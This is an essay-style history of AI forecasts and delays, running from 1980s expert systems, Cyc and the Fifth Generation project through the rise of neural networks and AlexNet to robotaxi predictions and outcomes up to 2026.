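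Slow computers were part of the problem. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik explained in *Expert Systems* (1986) that a program that reasoned from first principles took such small steps that it was usually too slow for large practical problems. Practical systems mostly relied on ready-made tactics instead. A faster computer would have helped with the reasoning, but someone would still have had to write down the principles.

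Senator (2026) adds in *Implications for AI Research* that many systems were commercially weak because they automated only a small part of somebody's job. Diagnosis, for example, is a small part of a doctor's work. If it took a tenth of the day and a program halved that time, the doctor would save 5 per cent of the day.

Expert systems were less profitable for most companies than for DEC. The chemical company DuPont had 100 systems in use in the late 1980s, which together saved an estimated $10 million a year. That averaged $100,000 per system, about the cost of employing one specialist to maintain it. DEC could spread the cost of its rules over tens of thousands of orders, but a smaller firm with equally complicated products would have needed nearly as many rules for far fewer orders.

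### Japan's plan and the Western response

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million plan. It aimed to develop computers that would reason with stored knowledge, along with AI software that would let people use them in ordinary Japanese. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, points out that the project was basic research, with no commercial products planned.

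Feigenbaum had advised the planners of the Fifth Generation project and praised it in a speech at its launch in Tokyo. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck wrote that Japan might reduce the United States to "the first great postindustrial agrarian society", and called for a national programme in response. Garvey thinks AI researchers had lost the credibility to raise money with promises, so Feigenbaum raised it with a threat instead.

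Feigenbaum himself later said that the book had a "huge influence" on the American programme. But it cannot explain every response. Thirteen American companies pooled their research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which they had begun to organise in 1982, before the book came out.

| Programme | Sponsor | Planned budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | $500 million over ten years |
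| Strategic Computing | DARPA | $1 billion over ten years |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion over five years |
| Alvey | Britain | $500 million over five years |

These sums also paid for chips and ordinary software, so AI's share was much smaller than the total of $3.5 billion.

The Japanese project built parallel computers, each with hundreds of processors, that ran logic programs. By the time it finished in 1992, ordinary workstations had improved so much that hardly anyone outside the project wanted the special machines, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The project trained many researchers but did not produce a computer that people could talk to as they would to an assistant.

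DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, begun in 1983, was almost a direct test of the view that slow computers were holding AI back. According to Haigh, its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware. The programme therefore paid for faster chips, parallel computers and applications, including a self-driving vehicle.

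In 1985 the vehicle drove about a kilometre of road at walking pace. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour on a straight, empty road. DARPA abandoned it at the end of that year. Moravec later estimated that following a road reliably takes about 100 MIPS, far more than most laboratory computers of the time could provide, so the planners were probably right that vision needed better hardware. But the programme's speech recognition progressed well on the available hardware, while its other projects disappointed. Work that DARPA funded at Carnegie Mellon in the same years became a basis for later self-driving vehicles.

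### The 1984 panel

By 1984 the main American AI conference felt like a trade show. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of that year's panel discussion, in which Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed, the Fifth Generation and every startup would fail, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some people called this the "AI winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, and even a milder version improbable, but he wanted researchers to guard against it.

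His colleague Roger Schank worried less about the public than about large companies. Many were setting up AI groups, and because trained people were scarce, they hired people who had read a book on the subject. He feared that when these groups failed to deliver, the companies' presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense and research money would disappear. He thought the boom was already harming research. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more money than researchers to spend it on, because so many were leaving to develop products. Schank admitted that he had made promises himself. Ten years earlier he had expected to solve his research problems in ten years, and he now thought fifty might not be enough.

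Two other speakers were calmer. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought the government would keep paying, and probably pay more. John McDermott argued that disappointed customers would adjust their expectations and stay, as long as the systems were of some use. Ohlander was wrong about government funding, at least at DARPA. John McDermott was right about DEC, which kept its expert systems because they saved money, but few other customers had that reason to stay.

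### After 1987

The companies that sold specialized AI computers were among the first to suffer. Most AI programmers wrote in the language Lisp, and two companies founded by people from MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had many more buyers, improved faster and soon ran Lisp well enough at a much lower price.

Expert system software companies sold shells, but most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge to put in one. Haigh compares these companies with the makers of relational databases, who also turned university research into general-purpose software in these years and did extremely well. Databases probably did better partly because a company's clerks filled them in the course of their ordinary work, whereas filling a shell took months of interviews between scarce specialists and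 even scarcer "knowledge engineers".

The outcome resembled Drew McDermott's worst case, though it was milder in several respects.

| Worst case in 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses | DARPA dropped the vehicle and moved its attention to high-performance computing |
| Japan gives up on computing | The Fifth Generation project ended without a market, but Japan kept making computers |
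| Every startup fails | Sales slumped and investors left, but some well-known firms lasted for years |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did, and companies relabelled rule-based software "business logic" |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Grants became harder to get, but university courses survived |

Investment in expert systems had reached about $1 billion a year in 1985, by the estimates that Senator cites. None of the four best-known companies he names became large, but they did not all disappear in one crash. Carnegie Group was sold in 1998 and Inference in 1999, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019.

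Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply to its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. Haigh doesn't give head counts, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Fashions in paper titles also changed quickly. At a conference for AI programs already in use, "expert" appeared in 8 of 21 titles in 1991 and in 1 of 17 in 1995. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalls that researchers were still worrying about an AI winter in 1993 to 1995.

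Muehlhauser found that the promises preceding this bust differed from the broken promises of the 1960s, although the bust is often described as a repeat of them. Enthusiasts of the early 1980s mostly expected useful programs for narrow tasks, not human-level AI. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992 turned up only three, two of them by Moravec, and all three extrapolated computing power without relying on expert systems. The failure of the expert-system companies was therefore a commercial disappointment and is little evidence of whether forecasts of human-level AI slipped again. It does show how far hand-written knowledge could go with ample funding. One project of the period, Cyc, did aim at general intelligence, and it ran for decades.

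### Cyc

Douglas Lenat had written two programs that made discoveries by trying out variations on their stored knowledge. One of them, EURISKO, won a war-game tournament with a fleet that no human player would have designed. Both programs eventually stopped producing worthwhile results, and Lenat concluded that they lacked common sense. In 1984 he began Cyc (named after the middle of "encyclopedia") to supply that common sense.

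Lenat (1995) gives examples of the common-sense facts that Cyc needed. Nobody eats while asleep. A person's nose is normally visible, but the heart is not. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Even children's encyclopedias omit such facts because their writers assume that every reader knows them. Lenat argued that a program without these facts cannot understand what it reads, so it cannot acquire them by reading. People therefore had to enter the first million or so by hand, in a logical language that the program could reason with. He expected Cyc to then understand enough to learn the rest from books and eventually make discoveries of its own.

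Lenat thought that giving a program a universal encyclopaedia, which Bar-Hillel had dismissed as hopeless for machine translation, was possible but would take a great deal of work. In 1986 he estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The higher figure matches the 2,000 person-years that Haigh reports. Lenat originally planned for the project to take ten years, and he expected that from the mid-1990s Cyc would learn mainly by reading.

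Accounts of Cyc's size differ widely. Haigh dates its start to 1983 and says Lenat had 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Other histories agree on July 1984. The whole MCC consortium had roughly 400 staff, of whom a few dozen worked on Cyc. The $500 million is probably a figure for all of MCC too, since 400 people at $125,000 a year each would cost that much over ten years. Cycorp, the company that took over the project at the end of 1994, puts the cost of the first decade at $100 million. That may be too high, because it comes to nearly $290,000 per person per year for a staff of 35. A reasonable estimate for the whole project up to the late 2010s is $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or $100,000 per person-year.

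Lenat's estimate of the labour was almost exactly right. By 2017 his team had put in about 2,000 person-years, and Cyc had some 24 million rules and assertions, nearly a hundred times the minimum he had set in 1986. The total later reached 30 million. Cycorp sold Cyc to companies and government agencies for specialised work, but the system never took over its own education. After the mid-1990s passed, Lenat kept predicting that this breakthrough was near, but it had not happened when he died in 2023.

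As Cyc's knowledge grew, it became harder to keep consistent and to search. A single set of facts soon contradicts itself, for example by stating both that Dracula is a vampire and that vampires do not exist. Lenat's team therefore divided Cyc into thousands of contexts, such as one for the novel and one for everyday life, but the program then had to work out which contexts a question belonged to. Extra knowledge could also make an answer harder to find, because of the combinatorial explosion. If ten facts might be relevant at each step of an argument, there are 100,000 possible five-step arguments, and if a hundred might be relevant, there are 10 billion.

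Unlike most symbolic AI projects, Cyc kept its funding through the AI winter, under one leader with one plan, while computers became thousands of times faster. A defender could argue that $200 million was still too little, but if either money or computing power had been the main obstacle, Cyc should have shown some sign of teaching itself as its rules multiplied from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions.

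Lenat was right that people seldom write down what everyone knows, but his argument did not account for programs learning such facts from text that never states them. Hardly any book says that people have to be awake to eat, yet countless stories have someone wake up and then have breakfast. Large language models later learned a great deal of common sense this way, though imperfectly. Nobody could have done this in 1984, because the digital text and computing power did not exist. Writing the facts by hand was therefore a reasonable thing to try at the time, though much less so twenty years later.

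### Reasoning with probabilities

Rules also handled uncertainty poorly, and adding more knowledge did not fix this. Most expert knowledge is uncertain, but a rule applies regardless of what else the program knows. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to each conclusion, but they combined these numbers using arbitrary formulas.

In the mid-1980s Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as a diagram with a table of probabilities for each item. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it rained last night and, independently, a 10 per cent chance that the sprinkler ran. Either one wets the grass, and nothing else does. The chance of wet grass is then

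1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

If the grass is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or 71 per cent. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, that is enough to explain the wet grass, and the chance of rain falls back to 20 per cent. A rule such as "if the grass is wet, it probably rained" still gives the old answer unless someone has added an exception for sprinklers. The network makes the adjustment as part of its arithmetic, so nobody has to write an exception.

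AI researchers had avoided probability partly because it seemed to require too many numbers. A complete probability table for 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million entries. In a network where each fact depends directly on at most three others, 20 × 8 = 160 numbers are enough. Pearl's 1988 book set out this method, and by 1995 the method had a prominent place in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the standard textbook.

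Haigh argues that the AI winter made the field more varied and more interesting, because researchers who lost faith in the dominant approach had room for others. Besides probability, they took up neural networks, programs that evolve by trial and error, and Rodney Brooks's simple robots, which reacted to their surroundings without planning. Brooks and his students later sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, and by the early 2010s it had about a dozen specialised ones.

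The dates support only part of this. Pearl's networks, the revival of neural networks in 1986 and IBM's statistical work on speech all began before the winter, so it did not produce them, though it may have made other researchers more willing to consider them. Scarcer grants also meant fewer places for doctoral students and junior researchers, including those who wanted to work on the new methods. The boom had hurt research too, if Schank was right that it drew scientists away. On balance, the winter probably changed what AI researchers worked on more than how fast they progressed.

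The case for a delay is stronger for the years before the boom. In a Leeds trial published in 1972, a program that used Bayes' rule correctly diagnosed the cause of severe abdominal pain in about 92 per cent of 304 patients, compared with about 80 per cent for the most senior doctor. The program was simpler than Pearl's networks and ran on an ordinary computer of the day. Doctors and statisticians followed up the work, but the leading AI laboratories kept writing rules.

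If those laboratories had taken up probability in the early 1970s, programs that reason well under uncertainty might have appeared about ten years sooner. But no decision Lenat could have made in 1984 would have given Cyc common sense by the 1990s, even with steady funding and ever faster computers.

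## Neural networks from 1986 to the ImageNet result of 2012

From 1986, anyone who had read about backpropagation could train a neural network with hidden layers, and ten years later banks were using such networks to read cheques. Yet most AI researchers paid neural networks little attention until October 2012, when one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The 1986 revival left no famous dated forecast to compare with what happened, so the questions here are how much earlier the 2012 result could have come and whether prejudice, slow computers or a shortage of training examples delayed it.

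### A success that did not spread

The cheque reader grew out of Yann LeCun's work on ZIP codes at Bell Laboratories. It used a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image. NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, according to Communications of the ACM. LeCun (2019) estimated in slides for a talk that it read 10 to 20 per cent of all cheques written in the United States in the early 2000s.

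Digits suited the small networks of the time because there are only ten of them, the images are small, and the Postal Service supplied labelled examples. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that LeCun and others got poor results when they tried larger and more complex images.

LeCun's slides list several reasons why few teams trained large networks between 1996 and 2006. A character recogniser with 500,000 connections took two weeks to train on a workstation, so a researcher with one machine could test about 26 designs a year. Large collections of labelled examples existed only for characters and speech. Researchers also had to write their own software, and LeCun's group did not release its code to the public until 2002. In an interview for *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a computer-vision researcher said that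 only five laboratories in the world knew how to train the networks and that other people's attempts failed.

### Why other methods looked better

The main rival came from LeCun's own employer. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik of Bell Laboratories published the method now known as the support vector machine (SVM). Like a perceptron, a basic SVM separates two classes by adding up weighted inputs. Many boundaries may separate the same examples, and the SVM chooses the one with the widest gap on either side. If each example x has a label y of +1 or −1, the program makes the weights w as small as possible while keeping

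y × (w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example.

Here w·x is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The width of the gap is 2 divided by the length of w, so the smallest weights give the widest gap.

This problem is convex, which means it resembles a bowl with a single lowest point, so a program that keeps going downhill will reach the best answer wherever it starts. The problem of training a neural network has many valleys, and no theorem guarantees that the program will end up in a good one.

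A straight boundary cannot compute exclusive-or from two inputs alone, but it can if the program also receives their product. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. A support vector machine (SVM) can use a kernel, a formula that compares two examples as if each included a huge number of such products, without calculating them. But the program may have to compare every pair of examples. LeCun's 7,291 training digits make about 27 million pairs, whereas 1.2 million photographs make 720 billion.

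This hardly mattered on the small datasets of the 1990s. In tests that LeCun and his colleagues published in 1998, the best network misread 0.7 per cent of new handwritten digits and the best SVM misread 0.8 per cent, after training on 60,000 examples. A researcher could get almost the same accuracy from an SVM, which was easier to train and better understood.

To classify photographs, researchers combined SVMs with hand-designed features. A typical program found distinctive points in a picture, described the edges around each one, and sorted these descriptions into a few hundred or thousand standard types. It then counted how often each type occurred, and the SVM learned to classify pictures from these counts. A photograph of a bicycle, for example, might contain many spoke-like patches and few furry ones. Because people had already decided what the program should measure, it had less to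 learn from examples.

That was an advantage when examples were scarce. Caltech 101, a standard test collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built as a doctoral student, had 9,000 images in 101 categories, or about 90 per category. A network with 60 million weights could have memorised them.

LeCun called the preference for convex methods a disease, "convexitis". In a 2007 talk, "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", he showed results in which neural networks beat SVMs, and argued that researchers should use whatever works best, even without a guarantee. Later experience supported him, since training large networks usually leads to solutions that are good enough. But in 2007 he had no test with a million photographs to prove his point.

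### What researchers remember and what the counts show

The evidence that other researchers excluded neural networks comes mostly from the recollections of those involved. Cardon and colleagues' interviewees recalled that conferences rejected LeCun's papers, that reviewers kept objecting that networks were not convex, and that nobody at one laboratory wanted to eat with him when he visited. One said that neural-network papers were unpublishable until 2010. In 2007 the main machine-learning conference, NIPS, rejected papers from a group of neural-network researchers, so the group held its own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and drove participants there.

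Cardon and colleagues drew on three interviews with French researchers who had all taken part in the revival and, having turned out to be right, had reason to remember their opponents as stupid. But outsiders give similar accounts. Timothy B. Lee, who wrote the Understanding AI article, took an AI course at Princeton in 2008 and came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater. Li, whose contest later made neural networks famous, recalled that most people in her field saw them as a museum piece.

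Citation counts are harder to interpret than the interviewees' memories of exile. Cardon and colleagues compared citations in about 106,000 publications on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic AI, and found that neural networks had regained the lead by the mid-1990s. This seems to contradict the memories, but the comparison is with symbolic AI, whereas the interviewees were complaining about supporters of SVMs. The chart also starts in 1935, before anyone wrote about perceptrons, so it must plot cited works by their own publication dates. The citing publications run up to 2018, and many of them probably cited papers from the 1990s only after neural networks had become famous.

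OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computation used to train well-known learning systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, with little sign of slowing during the AI winters. The people who kept working on such systems therefore used faster computers as they became available, although the figures do not measure how many people had given up.

Acceptance rates for neural-network papers and comparable SVM papers would be better evidence of prejudice, but none of these accounts includes them. The interviews show that some researchers dismissed neural networks without looking closely, but they do not establish that the networks' results on ordinary photographs would have persuaded an open-minded reader in 2000.

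The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a programme under Geoffrey Hinton in 2004. Its money probably mattered most because it let the small, scattered group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio meet and share techniques that were hard to learn from papers. Cardon and colleagues write that CIFAR was the group's only support, but universities and companies also paid the three men's salaries.

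### The 2012 competition

Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. She took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and her team collected 14 million photographs to illustrate them. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far, and a 2009 conference accepted her paper only for a poster session. To attract interest, she started an annual contest using part of the collection, with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories.

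A program guessed five labels for each new picture, and the result counted as an error if none of them was correct. SVMs won in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner barely improved on the first. Li began to wonder whether the collection was too large for any existing method.

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at Toronto, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes eight layers of adjustable connections with 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as in a network LeCun had published in 1998. The three trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video game graphics. They split it between the two GPUs because it was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on each.

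They also used two fairly new techniques. In the first, each hidden unit output its weighted sum if that was positive and zero otherwise, instead of using a smooth curve between 0 and 1. Such a curve flattens out for large sums, which makes the corrections tiny, whereas the replacement has a constant slope for all positive sums. The second technique, dropout, switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, which made it harder for the network to memorise particular pictures.

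| Entry | Error rate with five guesses |
|---|---|
| 2011 winner (SVM) | 25.8% |
| 2012 runner-up | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet network | 18.2% |
| AlexNet's winning entry (average of seven networks) | 15.3% |

The vision researcher in *Neurons spike back* remembered the scores as 17 per cent against 27, and the network as having 100 million weights. The researcher was right about the ten-point gap but wrong about the details, which helps in judging how far to trust the same person's account of the earlier years. The researcher also recalled that, after the presentation, Li asked LeCun whether the network was fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun said it was exactly the same. That was an exaggeration, given the newer techniques, but the basic design was more than twenty years old.

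### How early could it have worked?

OpenAI estimated the computation needed to train AlexNet. The network performs about 750 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for each picture. Backpropagation triples the work, and the training consisted of 90 passes through the 1.2 million pictures:

750 million × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 490 quadrillion FLOP.

OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet took 470 quadrillion floating-point operations (FLOP). A separate estimate, based on the running time of the two GPUs, came to 500 quadrillion. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. The largest training run before 2010 listed in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) used about 300 trillion FLOP, and AlexNet used roughly 1,600 times as much. At the earlier rate of one doubling every twenty months, record training runs would have taken nearly eighteen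 more years to reach AlexNet's size.

Dividing 470 quadrillion by the speed of older machines gives an idea of when someone could first have trained the same network. For 1990, *Speed of SPARC 330/370* (Bauman, 1990) reports a measurement of about 1.7 million operations a second on a Sun workstation rated at 2.7 million in a table in the Sun User Group's newsletter. For 2005, *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007) gives 165 billion for Nvidia's GeForce 7800 GTX. *GPU Computing* gives over 330 billion for its successor, the 8800 GTX, which went on sale in late 2006. The last column uses OpenAI's assumption that training uses a third of a GPU's speed. Bauman's figure doesn't need this correction because it comes from a realistic test.

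| Computer | Operations a second | Time at that speed | More realistic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1990 | 1.7 million | 8,800 years | 8,800 years |
| GeForce 7800 GTX, 2005 | 165 billion | 33 days | 100 days |
| GeForce 8800 GTX, 2006 | 330 billion | 16 days | 50 days |
| Two GTX 580s, 2012 | 3.2 trillion | 1.7 days | 5 days |

Nobody could have trained AlexNet in 1990. Even a Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time, would have needed more than five years at its full speed of about 2.7 billion operations a second. By 1997 the American nuclear weapons programme had a computer, ASCI Red, that could have trained it in about two weeks running at a third of its full speed. But ASCI Red cost around $50 million, which no vision laboratory could afford.

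The 2005 GPU was fast enough but had too little memory. *Gigabyte GV-NX78X256V-B Geforce 7800GTX Videocard Review* (Sun, 2005) tested a card with 256 megabytes, a twelfth of what each of AlexNet's cards had. AlexNet's sixty million weights, at four bytes each, would have taken up 240 megabytes, leaving almost no room for the pictures and the corrections to the weights. A laboratory would have had to use a smaller network or split the full one between several cards.

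Programming these cards was also awkward. Owens and colleagues explain that a researcher had to present each calculation as a drawing task, storing the numbers as if they were a surface pattern, having the card draw a rectangle, and reading the results from the colours of its points. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a system for writing ordinary programs for its GPUs, which removed most of this difficulty. So from about 2007 a university group with a few thousand dollars could have trained a network like AlexNet, though slowly.

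Better methods would have reduced the computing power required. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation. With those methods, the 2005 card would have needed just over two days, but the 1990 workstation would still have needed 200 years. Researchers found the improvements by running many experiments on fast machines, so they could hardly have found them all by 2005.

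The pictures could have come a little earlier than the GPUs. Li's team found candidates for each category with Google's image search, which opened in 2001, and then had people check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would take more than 18 years to do the checking. The team cut this to two years by using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, with three people looking at every picture. The website dates from 2005, but the contest needed only 1.2 million of the 14 million pictures, and undergraduates could have labelled that many in about a year and a half if the work shrinks in proportion.

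A determined group could therefore have collected a million labelled images by about 2003 or 2004. Before web search, finding them would have been much harder. The photo CDs that vision researchers often used in the 1990s held 100 pictures each, so a million pictures would have filled 10,000 discs, and no publisher sold nearly that many different discs.

The order in which neural networks succeeded at different tasks also suggests that data mattered. They worked first on characters and then on speech, the two areas where LeCun said large collections of data existed. According to Communications of the ACM, Hinton and two students took a few months at Microsoft in 2009 to match a speech recogniser that the company had been developing for over ten years. Neural networks succeeded with photographs last, three years after Li published ImageNet.

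Given these dates, a result like AlexNet's could realistically have come in about 2007 at the earliest. Someone would have had to start collecting pictures a few years before suitable GPUs existed, and to invent the newer training techniques or do without them. That would have been an unusual bet, but Li made a similar one in 2007 without neural networks in mind.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure. Her main example is neural networks, whose delayed recognition she discusses under the heading "The Lost Decades".

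An ordinary processor carries out instructions largely one after another and spends much of its time moving numbers to and from memory. A neural network needs millions of multiplications that do not depend on each other, so a chip that does many at once can train it much faster. Hinton and others had argued for such machines in the 1980s. Several groups built special chips for neural networks, but the chips had too few buyers to pay for new versions, and ordinary processors improved so quickly that they soon caught up with most special designs. GPUs avoided this problem because millions of people bought them to play games.

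Hooker compares two Google-linked experiments in recognising cats. The first, in 2012, used 16,000 processor cores, and the second did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs. In her account, software also put neural networks at a disadvantage, because AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, which were designed for symbols and logic and were cumbersome for writing neural networks.

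The figures for GPUs allow a rough estimate of how much the lottery mattered. In 2006 a leading graphics card performed 240 billion operations a second in tests, about nine times the theoretical maximum of 25.6 billion for a fast Intel processor. Owens and colleagues put the growth in processor speed at 1.4 times a year, so ordinary processors would have needed between six and seven years to match the card. Cardon and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in which a GPU trained networks up to 70 times faster, a gap that would have taken nearly thirteen years to close at the same rate. Without video games, a university group might therefore have had to wait until the 2020s to train AlexNet, although a company with 16,000 cores would not have.

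This supports Hooker's argument for the years after about 2000 but not for the decades before. A chip 70 times as fast as the 1990 workstation would still have taken more than a century to train AlexNet. The problem in 1990 was a shortage of computing power of every kind, as Hans Moravec had complained, rather than the wrong chip design. Hooker also goes too far in writing that ordinary processors could not train networks with several layers, because LeCun trained one on a Sun workstation in 1989.

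Her definition fits the 2012 victory less well than the earlier defeats. SVMs could run on GPUs too, as researchers at Berkeley had shown by 2008. AlexNet won a test of accuracy that SVMs had won twice, so it was better at the task as well as better suited to the hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that a good match between method and hardware can speed up research by concentrating effort on whatever existing machines do well, as happened after AlexNet.

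The hardware was only partly a matter of luck. Nvidia spent billions making its GPUs programmable despite investors' complaints, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had scientific work such as weather simulation in mind rather than neural networks. In 2009, Hinton told a conference that a thousand researchers should buy Nvidia's cards and then asked the company for a free one, but it refused. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop methods for new hardware before it is widely available. Neural-network researchers could have done more of this, since GPUs had been improving faster than ordinary processors for years and a few people had trained small networks on them by 2006.

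Until about 2005, researchers lacked both the computing power and the labelled pictures that neural networks needed for image recognition, and being more open-minded would not have given them either. After that, low expectations of neural networks and of very large data sets probably delayed the 2012 ImageNet result by about five years.

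## Forecasts since 2016: late driverless cars, early benchmark results

After 2012, neural networks no longer lacked computing power or sponsors. The largest version of Llama 3, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, so its training took roughly

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 38 trillion trillion FLOP,

or 80 million times as much as AlexNet's. That is a doubling every five to six months, compared with every twenty months before 2010. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, much of it for AI, and considerably more in 2025.

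Since 2016, driverless cars have arrived later than their makers predicted, while programs have passed tests of mathematics and language earlier than independent forecasters expected. These errors suggest that shortages of money and computing power were not the only causes of earlier delays. If they had been, forecasts from this period should have come true roughly on time.

### What the companies promised

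Between 2016 and 2018, several companies announced dates for driverless cars, mostly for use as taxis (robotaxis).

| Company and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels in a ride service in 2021 | Closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
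| Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Did not make the trip in that time |
| Uber, 2017 | Up to 24,000 Volvos for a self-driving fleet | Sold its self-driving unit in 2020 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
| Waymo and Jaguar, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars and 71,000 trips a day in 2026 |

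The Robot Report gives the size of Uber's planned order. In the last forecast, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) promised the cars within the first two years of production, which meant about 2022, while Waymo promised them only "in the next few years" in *Meet our newest self driving vehicle* (2018).

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has come closest to its forecast. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so a prediction of a small service by 2019 would have been only a year early. Large services have fallen much further behind the forecasts. *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (MATR, 2026) reports that Waymo had over 4,000 cars and provided more than 500,000 rides a week in September 2026, a fifth of the cars and a fourteenth of the trips in the 2018 forecast. The forecast assumed that each car would make 50 trips a day, or one every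 half hour around the clock, but Waymo's cars make about 18. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company's cars in California drove nearly half their miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026.

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in about two years, from 50,000 in May 2024, according to figures in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. At that rate, Waymo would reach a million trips a day around 2028. But growth has slowed in California, its largest market, where rides in September 2026 were only 8 per cent above the previous peak in April, so the delay will probably exceed six years.

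The other American services are smaller. Amazon's Zoox had carried a million riders by November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Tesla had registered more than 1,500 driverless cars in Texas by then, up from 42 in May, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Registrations do not show how many of the cars carry passengers.

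### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also reviews twenty predictions about self-driving cars that he gathered from executives in 2017. The target dates for eighteen had passed, and by his count none of those had come true, even late.

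By Brooks's strict standard, a car is driverless only if it never needs advice from a person at a remote centre, and Waymo's cars do need it. He had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He says Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service eight years before that date, but because it relied on remote staff, he did not mark his prediction wrong.

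Brooks had also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he agreed to count services with remote staff towards this total, but only where doing so did not change the result. Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given date, so a late arrival cannot prove them wrong.

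He was still far closer than the executives. His more recent predictions have been a little too pessimistic. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to expand from five cities to ten during the year, but by November it was running in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). He also thought Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was years from realistic use, but Tesla launched it in Austin that September, although a federal safety agency opened an investigation.

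### Why rare situations caused the slip

On ordinary roads, Waymo's cars have a very good safety record. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These are Waymo's own figures, but the gap is too large for small differences in method to explain.

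The failures that remain mostly involve unusual situations. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists earlier trouble with flooded streets and school buses. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars over construction zones in June but had not fixed the problem.

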